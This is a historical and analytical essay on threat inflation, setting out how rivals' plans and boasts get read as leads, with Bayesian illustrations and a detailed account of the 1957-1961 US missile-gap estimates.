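# Threat inflation from reading rivals' plans: the missile gap, Sputnik, Japan's Fifth Generation and the AI race

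## What threat inflation is and how a plan gets read as a lead

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports, or believing that it is. Much of the scholarly writing on it dates from the years after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, but the practice is older. Since the 1950s American officials and experts have several times concluded, often from what a rival had published or proclaimed, that the rival was ahead of the United States, or soon would be, in missiles, economic growth, computing and, most recently, artificial intelligence. A planning document, meaning a published statement of what a state or body intends to do, is evidence of intentions rather than of capability, which is what a rival can do now. A plan to acquire something usually means that the planner does not have it yet.

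The most exact definition comes from Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a study of how the Bush administration argued for the Iraq war. Kaufmann wanted to keep threat inflation apart from ordinary conservatism, the habit of leaning towards caution when the evidence is ambiguous. Any one of four marks is enough:

- claims that fall outside the range that disinterested experts would accept as plausible;
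- a steady run of worst-case assertions on factual questions that have little to do with one another;
- double standards in weighing intelligence, which let alarming reports through and hold reassuring ones back;
- circular reasoning, as when officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence of his weapons and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

If an analyst studies five unrelated questions and reaches a worst-case answer to every one, either the world is unusually bad or something other than the evidence is determining the answers.

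Thrall and Cramer, who edited a volume of essays on the subject, define threat inflation as an effort by elites to create concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". This definition covers only deliberate, or at least active, exaggeration, so it leaves out an official who sincerely misreads a foreign plan and alarms only the cabinet. Sincere misreading is common in the technology cases, so a broader definition that covers belief as well as presentation suits them better.

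Both definitions rely on a disinterested expert, who can be hard to find in security matters because governments hold most of the information. Both also judge a claim by the evidence people had when they made it, so an estimate can be wrong without being inflated. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, an official account of the American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, calls the estimates of future Soviet strength "reasonable, although erroneous". The CIA is not a neutral judge of its own estimates, but the distinction is sound. An alarm based on poor evidence can also turn out to be right by luck.

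### Error, institutional bias and deliberate exaggeration

Some overestimates are honest mistakes, made because analysts work with incomplete evidence and fill the gaps in predictable ways. The Quincy Institute's *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* collects the psychological findings: people see more threats than exist, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and judge a war more likely when they can easily imagine the events leading to it. Not all of these tendencies exaggerate threats. The Quincy Institute concedes that someone who already believes a rival is harmless will look for confirmation of that too.

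Institutional bias can lead honest people to inflate threats. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues that a defence programme brings large benefits to a few organisations and spreads its cost thinly over every taxpayer, so it has organised defenders and almost no organised opponents. The defenders also control much of the information, since few people outside government can afford to track foreign missiles. Threat inflation, it argues, "need not involve lying", because a speaker can describe a possible disaster and leave out how probable it is, like someone who warns a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire slope about avalanches by describing skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies.

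Competition between agencies ought to correct some of this. If the army exaggerates an enemy to win money for soldiers, the air force has a reason to object. But this check is weak when no rival agency stands to lose, and agencies that do object can still lose the argument, as the US Army and Navy did over Soviet missiles.

Deliberate exaggeration is a different kind of threat inflation, because the speaker knows the claim is overstated or avoids finding out. Kaufmann puts the Iraq case in this category, arguing that senior officials had settled on a policy and picked intelligence for its political usefulness. Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, later said that the administration had chosen weapons of mass destruction as "the one issue that everyone could agree on". But Kaufmann goes too far in clearing the intelligence agencies of mistakes. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence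 Committee found that most of the main judgments in the agencies' October 2002 estimate overstated the underlying reporting or lacked support in it, so the intelligence that officials picked from was already skewed.

Hawks are not the only ones who persuade through fear. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, describes a long tradition of it in both American parties, and uses climate change as an example alongside China.

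How much weight each source of error deserves is disputed. The Cato Institute's chapter treats deliberate misleading by leaders as the main cause of national errors about threats. It suggests that scholars overdiagnose misperception because it flatters them to think that leaders need experts to correct their judgment. The criticism is fair, but Cato and Quincy both favour a more restrained American foreign policy, which gives them their own reason to suspect people who sound alarms. Private papers are the best evidence, where they exist, because they show whether officials believed what they were telling the public. The direction of the mistakes is also useful evidence. Ignorance alone should produce some estimates that are too high and some that are too low. If they are all too high, ignorance alone does not explain them, although a shared mistaken assumption might.

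### Boasts, targets, budgets, programmes and capabilities

People who speak of a rival's "plans" often run together five things that differ a great deal as evidence.

A *boast* is a claim about present strength that a speaker can make without spending or building anything. A *target* names a future level of achievement and usually a date. An *announced budget* names a sum of money, which may include spending already under way or money expected from provinces and companies. A *funded programme* has money in its accounts and people at work. A *deployed capability* exists and works, such as missiles on launchers, a computer that customers use, or an AI model that outsiders can run and test. Overreading a rival means treating something early in that list as if it came later. Underreading happens too, because a rival can build what it never announced. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949,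 came years before the date that American intelligence had thought most probable, and no published plan had revealed it.

The main episodes differ a good deal in what the alarm rested on.

| Years | Episode | What the alarm mainly rested on |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–1945 | Fear of a German atomic bomb | The known quality of German physics, with no plan in hand |
| 1957 | Sputnik | A real capability, a satellite in orbit, which many Americans took as a sign of a much wider lead |
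| 1957–1961 | The missile gap | Soviet boasts, some test launches and American projections |
| Late 1950s to mid-1960s | Soviet growth and cybernetics | Published production targets and official enthusiasm for computing |
| 1981 to early 1990s | Japan's Fifth Generation computer project | A published research plan, then a funded programme |
| 2017 to 2026 | China's AI plans | A government plan with a target date of 2030, then budgets, and increasingly models that outsiders can test |

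Only some of these alarms grew out of actual planning documents, most clearly those over Japan's project and China's AI plan. In the missile case, the Americans had no Soviet deployment schedule to misread, and in effect they wrote one themselves. The German case involved no document. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts that Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, after his armaments chief and physicists estimated that a bomb would take three or four years. The American scientists did not know this, and the article acknowledges that they were right to press ahead given the intelligence they had. By the definitions above, they made an error but did not inflate the threat.

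The language of the missile gap is still in use. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) lists a hypersonic missile gap, a microelectronics gap, an artificial intelligence gap and even a cobalt gap among current American worries about China. Calling something a gap implies that somebody has measured both sides.

### The chain from plan to lead

Suppose a rival government publishes a plan to lead the world in some technology within ten years. Four things must happen for the plan to produce a lead, and each can be given a rough, illustrative probability.

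1. The government means it. The document sets out a real intention and was not written mainly for show: 0.9.
2. Resources follow. Given a real intention, money and skilled people arrive in something like the promised amounts: 0.7.
3. Execution succeeds. Given the resources, the programme produces what it set out to produce: 0.6.
4. The result outruns one's own progress. Given success, the rival's achievement is better than what one's own side has by then: 0.5.

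The chance that all four happen is the product:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19

The chance that every step succeeds is a little under one in five, although no single step looked unlikely. A reader who goes from "they plan to lead" to "they will lead" has in effect treated every step as certain.

Arguments about foreign plans often dwell on the first step, whether the government is serious. Proof of its sincerity would raise the first figure from 0.9 to 1 and the product from 0.19 to 0.21. Discovering that one's own programme is stalling might raise the last figure from 0.5 to 0.8 and the product from 0.19 to about 0.30. With these numbers, a close look at one's own laboratories could change the estimate several times as much as certainty about the rival's sincerity.

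The last step is also the easiest to skip, because a plan describes only one competitor. According to the CIA's account, for example, the missile gap came from comparing the missile strength the United States then planned with estimates of what the Soviet Union would have in future. The United States could change its plans, and did, while the Soviet figure was a guess that assumed a nearly all-out effort.

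Multiplying probabilities can mislead, because anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by splitting the path to it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability. Success at one step also tends to make success at the others more likely, since a government that cares about the goal will fund the work and replace managers who fail. Each figure above therefore assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, and an analyst who forgets this will set the later figures too low. The rival might instead gain a lead another way, such as through a private company that isn't in the plan. So 0.19 is the chance that this plan produces a lead by this route, and the total chance of a lead is somewhat higher. The figure applies to the end of the ten years and doesn't show who leads today.

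### How far a plan should move the odds

A different calculation, the likelihood ratio, shows how strongly a published plan supports the claim that the rival leads now. It measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here, it compares how often leading countries publish such plans with how often trailing countries do.

Trailing countries often publish plans to lead, usually because they want to catch up. If a leading country would publish such a plan nine times in ten and a trailing country three times in four, then seeing the plan multiplies the odds that the country is ahead by 0.9 divided by 0.75, or 1.2.

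Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by that ratio. If the earlier evidence made a present lead 20 per cent likely, the old odds were 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.2 gives odds of 0.30, which is a probability of 0.30 ÷ 1.30, or about 0.23. The plan therefore raises a careful reader's estimate from 20 per cent to about 23. A jump to 70 per cent would imply a ratio of more than 9, meaning that leaders publish such plans more than nine times as often as laggards do.

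The likelihood ratio can fall below 1. If trailing countries publish plans to lead nine times in ten, and leaders, which need them less, only six times in ten, the ratio is about 0.67, and the probability that a country with such a plan already leads falls from 20 per cent to about 14. A plan that urgently calls for overtaking the United States may be mild evidence that its writers think they are behind.

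The error grows with the number of texts. A national plan leads to ministry plans, provincial plans, speeches and newspaper editorials. If an analyst treats ten such texts as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the odds multiply by about 6.2 and the probability rises from 20 per cent to 61. Nearly all of that increase is double counting, because the ten texts repeat one decision.

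The same plan may be much stronger evidence for a different claim, for instance that the government will spend heavily on the technology over the next five years. If a country that is going to spend heavily is four times as likely to publish such a plan as one that is not, the plan raises the estimated chance of heavy spending from 20 per cent to 50 per cent. Readers go wrong when they treat the plan as equally strong evidence for both claims.

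### Cheap talk, signals and indices

Economists' work on "cheap talk", meaning talk that does not itself change anyone's payoff, explains much of why the ratio is so close to 1. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who applies to a firm with two jobs, one suited to high ability and one to low. Sally knows her ability and the firm does not. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the firm believes her. If instead the demanding job pays better and she wants it whether or not she is able, she will claim high ability either way, so the firm learns nothing from the claim. Whether a claim is informative therefore depends on whether the speaker would want to be believed even if it were false.

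A government that gains prestige, investment or deterrence from looking strong is like the second Sally, so its statements about its own strength carry little information, however detailed they are. But ministries and companies at home also rely on the plan to know where the money is going, and a government that misled them would undermine its own programme. On priorities, then, the plan is more like the first Sally's answer. The same text can be a fair guide to where a state will put its effort and a poor guide to how well it is doing.

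In an intermediate case that Farrell and Rabin describe, Sally would like the firm to think her somewhat abler than she is, but not so much abler that she ends up in a job she cannot do. Vague statements can then still be informative, though they become vaguer as the temptation to exaggerate grows. Governments face similar limits, since looking too strong may provoke a rival into rearming or cutting off supplies. The advice for a listener is to start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, as Farrell and Rabin put it, "Why would she want me to think that?"

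Robert Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) that even costless diplomatic statements can carry real information. Because a threat may ruin the whole relationship, a less determined state has a reason not to bluff. The argument is persuasive for threats but weaker for claims of technical progress, since boasting about a computer rarely puts a relationship at risk.

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals are statements or gestures that an actor can easily make whether or not they are true. Indices are features of behaviour that, as Jack Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* (2000), are too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. Scholars now usually speak of cheap talk and costly signals. In Jervis's terms, boasts and targets are signals,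 while a working missile is an index. An announced budget begins as a signal and becomes something like an index as the money is spent.

An index is evidence only of particular things. Heavy spending is hard to fake and is strong evidence of a government's priorities, but it is much weaker evidence of results, because money can be wasted. Putting a satellite in orbit proves that a country has a powerful rocket, not that it has better schools. States can also manipulate indices, a subject that Jervis took up at length. The *Bulletin* cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings on how easily a rival could fake advances in AI, where a staged demonstration may pass for a real advance. That warning applies less to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published, because anyone can download it and check.

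### Mirror-imaging, and what leaders and agencies look at

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival will act as one's own side would in its place. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the closing chapter of the CIA veteran Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), warns analysts against filling gaps in their knowledge that way. An American official reading a rival's plan, used to programmes that Congress has authorised and funded, may assume that a foreign target has the same backing when its main purpose was to spur on local officials. Or the official may ask what the United States would do with a new technology, answer "build as many as possible", and write that answer into the estimate of what the rival will do.

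Mirror-imaging can also understate a threat. In September 1962 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because the move looked so unwise from Washington, but the missiles were already on their way. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, defended it afterwards, and the CIA's *Revisiting Sherman Kent's Defense* uses the episode to teach analysts not to expect foreign leaders to calculate as American ones do. Whether the bias overstates or understates a threat depends on what the analysts' own side would do in the rival's place.

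In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence observers pay attention to when they judge an adversary's long-term political intentions. She used more than 30,000 archival documents to examine British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American assessments of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. She tested whether observers look at costly actions, such as invasions and treaties, at changes in military strength, or, as her own "selective attention thesis" holds, at whatever stands out to them because of their beliefs and their jobs.

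The third account did best. Leaders relied on vivid personal impressions, above all from meetings. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances. Reagan's talks with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change his mind about Soviet aims. Actions that involved real sacrifice or risk often failed to settle what a rival intended. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, went on believing in Soviet expansionism despite a series of major Soviet concessions. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, did not treat even the invasion of Afghanistan as proof of expansionism.

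Intelligence agencies counted weapons. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff calculated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. The American agencies sometimes used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, and then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions. Kaufmann lists similar circular reasoning as a mark of threat inflation, though here nobody need have meant to deceive. Leaders seldom drew on the agencies' formal estimates when judging intentions. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, recalled that when he briefed a president who had just met the Soviet leader, he had to concede that "maybe he understood Brezhnev better than we".

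Yarhi-Milo's evidence has limits here because all three of her cases concern Western democracies looking at undemocratic rivals, she did not try to settle who judged correctly, and she studied political intentions, not technology. Still, she expected leaders to give little weight to abstract, colourless material such as an adversary's doctrinal manuals, and a five-year plan is similarly colourless. If the same habits hold for technology, a planning document should alarm few presidents by itself. Somebody first has to turn it into something presidents and agencies do notice, such as a number of missiles, a date by which the rival will be ahead, or a story about a visit to a foreign laboratory. The conditions in the original text can easily be lost in the process.

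## The missile gap: Soviet claims and projections in place of evidence

A supposed bomber gap preceded the missile gap. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new long-range bombers that Americans called Bisons. Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed, estimated future production from the floor space of the Moscow factory, and added a second factory that it expected the Soviet Union to open. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, the American intelligence agencies' agreed judgment with dissents in footnotes, allowed for the Soviet Union having 500 bombers within four or five years that could reach the United States. CIA economists under Edward Proctor then studied the tail numbers in photographs of Bisons. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, so the factory was building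 in batches of five where the Air Force had assumed ten. Output was about half the estimate, and the Air Force's guess about a second factory proved false. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes the episode in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap.

Kaplan argues that the missile gap grew directly out of this failure. The new fear was of the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from the Soviet Union and against which there was no defence. Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence simply changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500, but the documents support only part of his account.

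### Where the figure of 500 came from

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and in October it launched the Sputnik satellite. On 10 December the American intelligence chiefs approved the conclusions of a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). The estimate projected that the Soviet Union would have up to ten prototype missiles in the hands of trained troops between mid-1958 and mid-1959. About a year after that it could have 100, and two or at most three years after the first ten it could have 500.

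The drafters did not know which factories, if any, were making ICBMs, and they had no direct evidence of preparations to make them in quantity. They reasoned that because Soviet leaders wanted the missile badly and Soviet industry could build it, the resources would follow. They then worked out what a force of 500 missiles would require. One version put them on 50 trains of 110 to 120 cars each, with some 500 miles of new sidings, for about $2.5 billion. Another put them in hardened underground sites for $3.5 billion. The launch and guidance crews would need about 28,000 men.

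All of this was a feasibility exercise. The drafters wrote that they had "selected arbitrarily" the figures of 500 missiles and 50 launching facilities, and that they had "no evidence that the USSR is actually planning to carry out" such a programme. This caveat is in paragraph 31 of the discussion, and the agencies also circulated the conclusions separately. Readers who had only the conclusions could learn from a footnote that 500 was an arbitrary definition of a "substantial" capability, but they would not learn that the drafters had no evidence of Soviet plans to build that many.

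The figure of 500 dates from December 1957, when the CIA's later histories also place the start of the trouble. Kaplan, relying on a 1963 memorandum, attributes the figure to the estimate of 12 November. But the summary of that estimate, the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), projects only "a few (say 10)" Soviet prototypes in 1959 or possibly earlier, and a footnote marks even this as tentative until the special estimate was finished.

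Kaplan's dates for the 500 missiles, the end of 1962 or the end of 1961 in a crash programme, fit the next estimate better than the December one. The State Department has since published that estimate, issued in August 1958, as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. It put the possible Soviet force at 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or at the latest 1962. Sources also differ on the December timetable. A CIA briefing paper, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, puts the 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962, two to three years after the first ten missiles, while a 1968 internal CIA review puts them between mid-1960 and mid-1961, only two years after.

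Projections of large Soviet bomber and missile forces overlapped for a while, so missiles did not simply replace bombers in the estimates. In the November estimate, five weeks after Sputnik, the agencies still expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by mid-1960. In mid-1961 they credited it with about 150. The December drafters admitted that their figure of 500 missiles was arbitrary, so it may well have been left over from the bomber argument, as Kaplan suspects, but nothing in the text proves it.

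In August 1958 the analysts again warned that the figures of 100 and 500 missiles "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". They were estimating how many missiles Soviet industry could produce if it tried, which was a reasonable thing to study. But a policymaker who hears that the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles by 1961 will probably prepare for that many. The CIA's reviewer later classed the December figure as the greatest overestimate of the period.

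### How Khrushchev's boast became a finding

On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He had made similar boasts before, but this one came during a crisis over Berlin, and Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, wanted an assessment. He gave the job to Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's guided missiles branch. The branch had only limited new evidence on Soviet ICBMs that winter, so Inlow asked the agency's radio propaganda analysts to study Moscow's statements. In June, Inlow and Proctor wrote a paper on the result. According to the internal CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, also in the Bird and Bird volume, they accepted as fact that mass production had begun, as Inlow had in a January memorandum for the White House.

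In the 1960 update of the missile estimate, also published as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, analysts gave reasons for the belief that series production was under way. More than two years had passed since the first test, most tests had succeeded, and the rate of testing had risen since early 1959. They wrote that this lent "credibility" to Khrushchev's claim. In the same paragraph they reported that an exhaustive re-examination had failed to establish a production rate or identify any operational launching site away from the test range.

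The three reasons show that the Soviet Union had a missile good enough to produce, but they are not evidence of a production line. A government that meant to bluff would have had the same missile and the same test record, so the tests did little to show whether the Soviet Union was bluffing. Yet the analysts used the tests to support the boast, and used the boast in place of evidence of factories.

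The analysts did have some reason to trust Moscow. In December 1957 the agencies had observed that Soviet announcements of this type usually rested on actual performance or assured capability, and the announcement of the ICBM test that August had been true. But American radar could track a test flight, so a false claim would have been caught. In 1959 nobody outside the Soviet Union could check a claim about its factories, yet the analysts gave that claim the trust Khrushchev's government had earned on claims they could verify.

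Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush were analysts at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force. Their *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1966) examined Soviet statements from 1957 to 1961 and concluded that Soviet leaders had deliberately deceived the West about the pace and size of the missile programme. The leaders hoped to gain the political benefits of a large force, especially over Berlin, without having built one. Khrushchev's statements could often be defended as literally true. In November 1959 he told Soviet journalists that one factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year, but he didn't mention how far the rockets could fly. The Soviet Union did have many shorter-range missiles, which could hit Europe.

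Deception cannot be the whole explanation, because the Americans arrived at their figure of 500 fourteen months before Khrushchev's speech of February 1959. He encouraged them to go on believing a number they had worked out themselves.

### The projections of 1960 and the force that existed

By mid-1959 the test record no longer fitted a crash programme. In August Dulles convened a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. At its previous meeting, in November 1958, the panel had expected another 20 to 30 Soviet ICBM tests by July 1959, for a total of 30 to 40. The Soviet Union had carried out only 15 more, for a total of 25. The experts decided that the programme was "deliberate" and that the Soviet Union could deploy only about ten missiles in the short term.

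The panel nevertheless concluded that the Soviet Union might have as many as 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962. It had revised its view of the pace of testing but kept its estimate of the eventual force close to the old one. The panel correctly judged the weight of the missile, later known as the SS-6, at about 500,000 pounds and came fairly close on its thrust. The technical evidence was good, but it did not show how many missiles the Soviet leaders had ordered.

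The next estimate, NIE 11-8-59, was formally approved on 9 February 1960. It was the first to measure Soviet strength mainly by missiles on launchers, ready to fire. The analysts tied the low end of the range to the output of one factory and the high end to that of two. Parkinson and Potter later compared the projections with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

| Launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
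|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' projection | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force dissent | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The agreed American range for Soviet missiles was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961 and four to five times too high for mid-1963. The error shrank because the Soviet Union eventually built missiles in quantity, and later in the decade American estimates were too low. American analysts had assumed that a missile that passed its tests would be widely deployed. But the SS-6 was enormous, had to be moved by rail and used a fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long, and Soviet leaders deployed only a handful while engineers worked on a smaller successor.

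Lowering the estimates of Soviet missiles was politically awkward. In 1959 the defense secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said that there was no gap, and explained that the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. This was a better basis for an estimate, but the timing looked convenient in an election year. At a closed hearing on 29 January, Senator Lyndon Johnson wanted Dulles to explain "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles answered that the revision also reflected new evidence about the Soviet programme. The senators were sceptical, and Parkinson and Potter believe that their hostility influenced the next several estimates.

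### Nobody had found the missiles

After the hearing, Dulles ordered a search through everything the agencies had. In April 1960 a working group finished classifying about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. It rated none as probable and four as possible, left twelve undetermined, and judged the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

Inlow and Proctor also asked what a Soviet programme of 500 missiles would look like from outside. American contractors told them what it took to install missiles in the United States, and from this Inlow estimated that the Soviet programme would need hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000, along with many factories. This was a good use of American experience, because Inlow assumed only that construction takes about as many people in one country as in another, not that Soviet leaders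 would want what Americans wanted. A workforce of that size should have left traces in many places, and the analysts had found none.

Howard Stoertz, a Soviet specialist who had served on the staff of the Office of National Estimates, reviewed the episode for the CIA in November 1968. According to his talking paper, filed in the agency's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the estimators decided that they could not take a lack of firm evidence of deployment to mean that no missiles had been deployed. This is logically correct, since a secretive state might hide its missiles. But a lack of evidence can still make deployment less likely, and how much less depends on the chance that a real force would have been noticed.

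Suppose, for illustration, that American intelligence had a 15 per cent chance of finding any one launch complex. With twelve complexes, about the number that the agencies later thought existed, the chance of missing every one would be:

0.85¹² ≈ 0.14

If there were only one complex, the chance of missing it would be 0.85. The chance of finding nothing if the force were large was 0.14, so the likelihood ratio is 0.14 divided by 0.85, or about 0.17. An analyst who had thought a large force and a tiny one equally likely should, after finding nothing, have put the probability of a large force at about 14 per cent. This calculation assumes that each complex had an independent chance of being found, which makes the evidence against a large force look too strong. The U-2, the high-altitude American spy plane, had not flown over large parts of the Soviet Union, and several complexes in the same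 unphotographed region would all have been missed. The real ratio was therefore closer to 1, though still below it.

The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) shows that the intelligence agencies disagreed in June 1961 about why they had still confirmed no launching facility away from the test range. The majority thought either poor intelligence coverage or a small deployment could explain this and could not be sure which, but they nevertheless estimated 50 to 100 launchers. They based this figure mainly on "our sense of the tempo of the program" and a judgment about how much the agencies had probably missed.

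The Army and Navy dissented, arguing that the Soviet missile was twice the size of the American Atlas, used awkward fuel and depended on railways. Deploying it would therefore require such large building works that American intelligence would have noticed any substantial programme. They wrote that the near absence of evidence strengthened the conclusion that little or no deployment had taken place.

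The Air Force drew the opposite conclusion from the same missing evidence, which it attributed to Soviet secrecy, and estimated at least 120 launchers. Its intelligence chief had about 20 more suspect areas under study, and said that if some of these proved to be mistakes, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them". It is hard to see what observation could have changed his mind. Officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and long-range missiles, went further and gave briefings claiming that Soviet missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

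### A forecast compared with a schedule

The missile gap depended on comparing American plans, which could change, with a guess at a nearly all-out Soviet effort. That comparison showed only that a modest programme would be smaller than an all-out one. According to Kaplan, the American plans were for 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

The CIA review points out that the intelligence agencies neither made such comparisons nor published their estimates, which both the administration's critics and its defenders drew on in public. But the agencies knew what their figures were for, and the 1957 estimate had described the psychological, political and possible blackmail advantages the Soviet Union would gain by having an ICBM before the United States did.

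Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, offered a subtler version of the fear in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. He argued that the number of American weapons that would survive a surprise attack mattered, not the number of missiles on each side. SAC's bombers sat on a few exposed bases. His point was sound and would have justified dispersing the bombers even if the Soviet threat lay some years off, but the urgency came from the same intelligence estimates.

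RAND's strategists knew less about those estimates than they thought. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the national estimates to contractors, so RAND saw only the Air Force's figures or SAC's higher ones. Its analysts tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, which they considered a generous allowance for error. By then the Army and Navy were forecasting about 50 missiles for mid-1961, and the true number would be 4. The analysts had set their range around a single service's figure, so their tests did not cover the actual number.

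### Estimates that suited budgets

The dispute between the services was at its sharpest in the estimate of August 1960. For mid-1963 the Air Force expected 700 Soviet ICBMs, Dulles favoured 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes. The gap between the services was still there in the estimate of June 1961:

| Launchers in | Main estimate | State Department | Army and Navy | Air Force | Actual |
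|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 50–100 | 75–125 | "a few" | at least 120 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 50–100 | 300 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 200–450 | 100–200 | 550 | 91 |

Each service's estimate of the Soviet force matched its interest. The Air Force flew the bombers and was building the land-based missiles. A large Soviet force gave it more targets and a reason to expect heavy losses, which both justified more aircraft and missiles. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for the same money. Kaplan notes that Air Force leaders accepted advice to disperse the bombers and keep some in the air, which created a need for more planes, but resisted underground shelters, which might have reduced that need.

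The same interests shaped what reached the Senate. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas, had once worked for Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the Air Force. In the summer of 1958 Lanphier told Symington that the CIA was hiding Soviet ICBM tests. Symington took him to see Dulles, whose staff had counted six tests. Lanphier knew that Convair needed at least 20 tests before it could call a missile ready. He saw that six were too few for the Soviet Union to deploy 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960, as estimated, and concluded that the count of tests was wrong. A committee that Dulles asked to investigate found no evidence for this and thought that Lanphier's sources had probably been counting shorter-range missiles too. Over the following months Dulles and his staff slowly came to accept that the estimate was wrong instead.

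The agencies' self-interest does more to explain why their estimates of Soviet ICBMs differed than why they were too high. The CIA and the State Department had no missiles to buy, yet both estimates were far too high, and State's was higher than the CIA's. Even the Army and Navy, whose estimates were the most accurate, overestimated the numbers for 1962 and 1963. All the agencies assumed that the Soviet government would deploy an ICBM quickly once it had one that worked. According to Stoertz's review, their basic mistake was to expect a much faster deployment than the Soviet leaders had probably authorised.

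Suspicion of motives also did harm. Kaplan reports that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the Army and Navy figures seriously, partly because low numbers so plainly suited those services. The Navy's intelligence chief also had a poor record, having refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. These were reasonable grounds for caution about the figures, but they did not weaken the two services' sound argument about the size of the missile and the building work it required.

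The State Department's dissent is the best argument in the record for planning against the worst case. Roger Hilsman, the department's intelligence chief, argued in June 1961 that policymakers needed to know the largest Soviet force the evidence allowed as well as the most likely one. He put the maximum at 200 launchers. Separating the possible from the probable is good practice, and it would have helped readers in 1957. But the less analysts know, the higher the maximum they must allow for, so Hilsman's figure reflected the poor state of American intelligence more than anything the Soviet Union had done.

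In *Britain and the Missile Gap* (2008), the intelligence historian Huw Dylan found that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee expected a smaller Soviet ICBM force than the Americans did, although the allies shared much of their information. Part of the reason may be that a high ICBM count would have done little to help the British armed services argue for more resources, since ICBMs were built to reach America and Britain was already within range of shorter-range Soviet missiles. The comparison suggests that the evidence did not require estimates as high as the American ones. It is weaker evidence that the British method was better, because the British got much of their information from the Americans.

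### How satellites and a spy settled the matter

U-2 flights might have ended the argument earlier, but President Eisenhower stopped them over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy because he worried about Soviet protests and hoped for arms control talks. After the flights resumed, the mission of 1 May 1960 was to photograph suspected ICBM complexes at Plesetsk and Yur'ya in the north. The Soviet Union shot down the plane and captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, and the overflights ended.

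In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from Corona, its secret programme of photographic satellites. That mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights, though they were less detailed. The first pictures gave no direct evidence about ICBM deployment. A flight in December photographed an ICBM site at Plesetsk, and by June and July 1961 better pictures had revealed two complexes.

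Wide coverage mattered more than any single picture because the Americans were trying to prove a negative. In the illustration above, raising the chance of seeing each complex from 15 to 60 per cent cuts the chance of missing all twelve from about one in seven to about one in 60,000. As the satellites covered more of the country, analysts could show that many suspected sites were not ICBM sites or were only in the early stages of construction.

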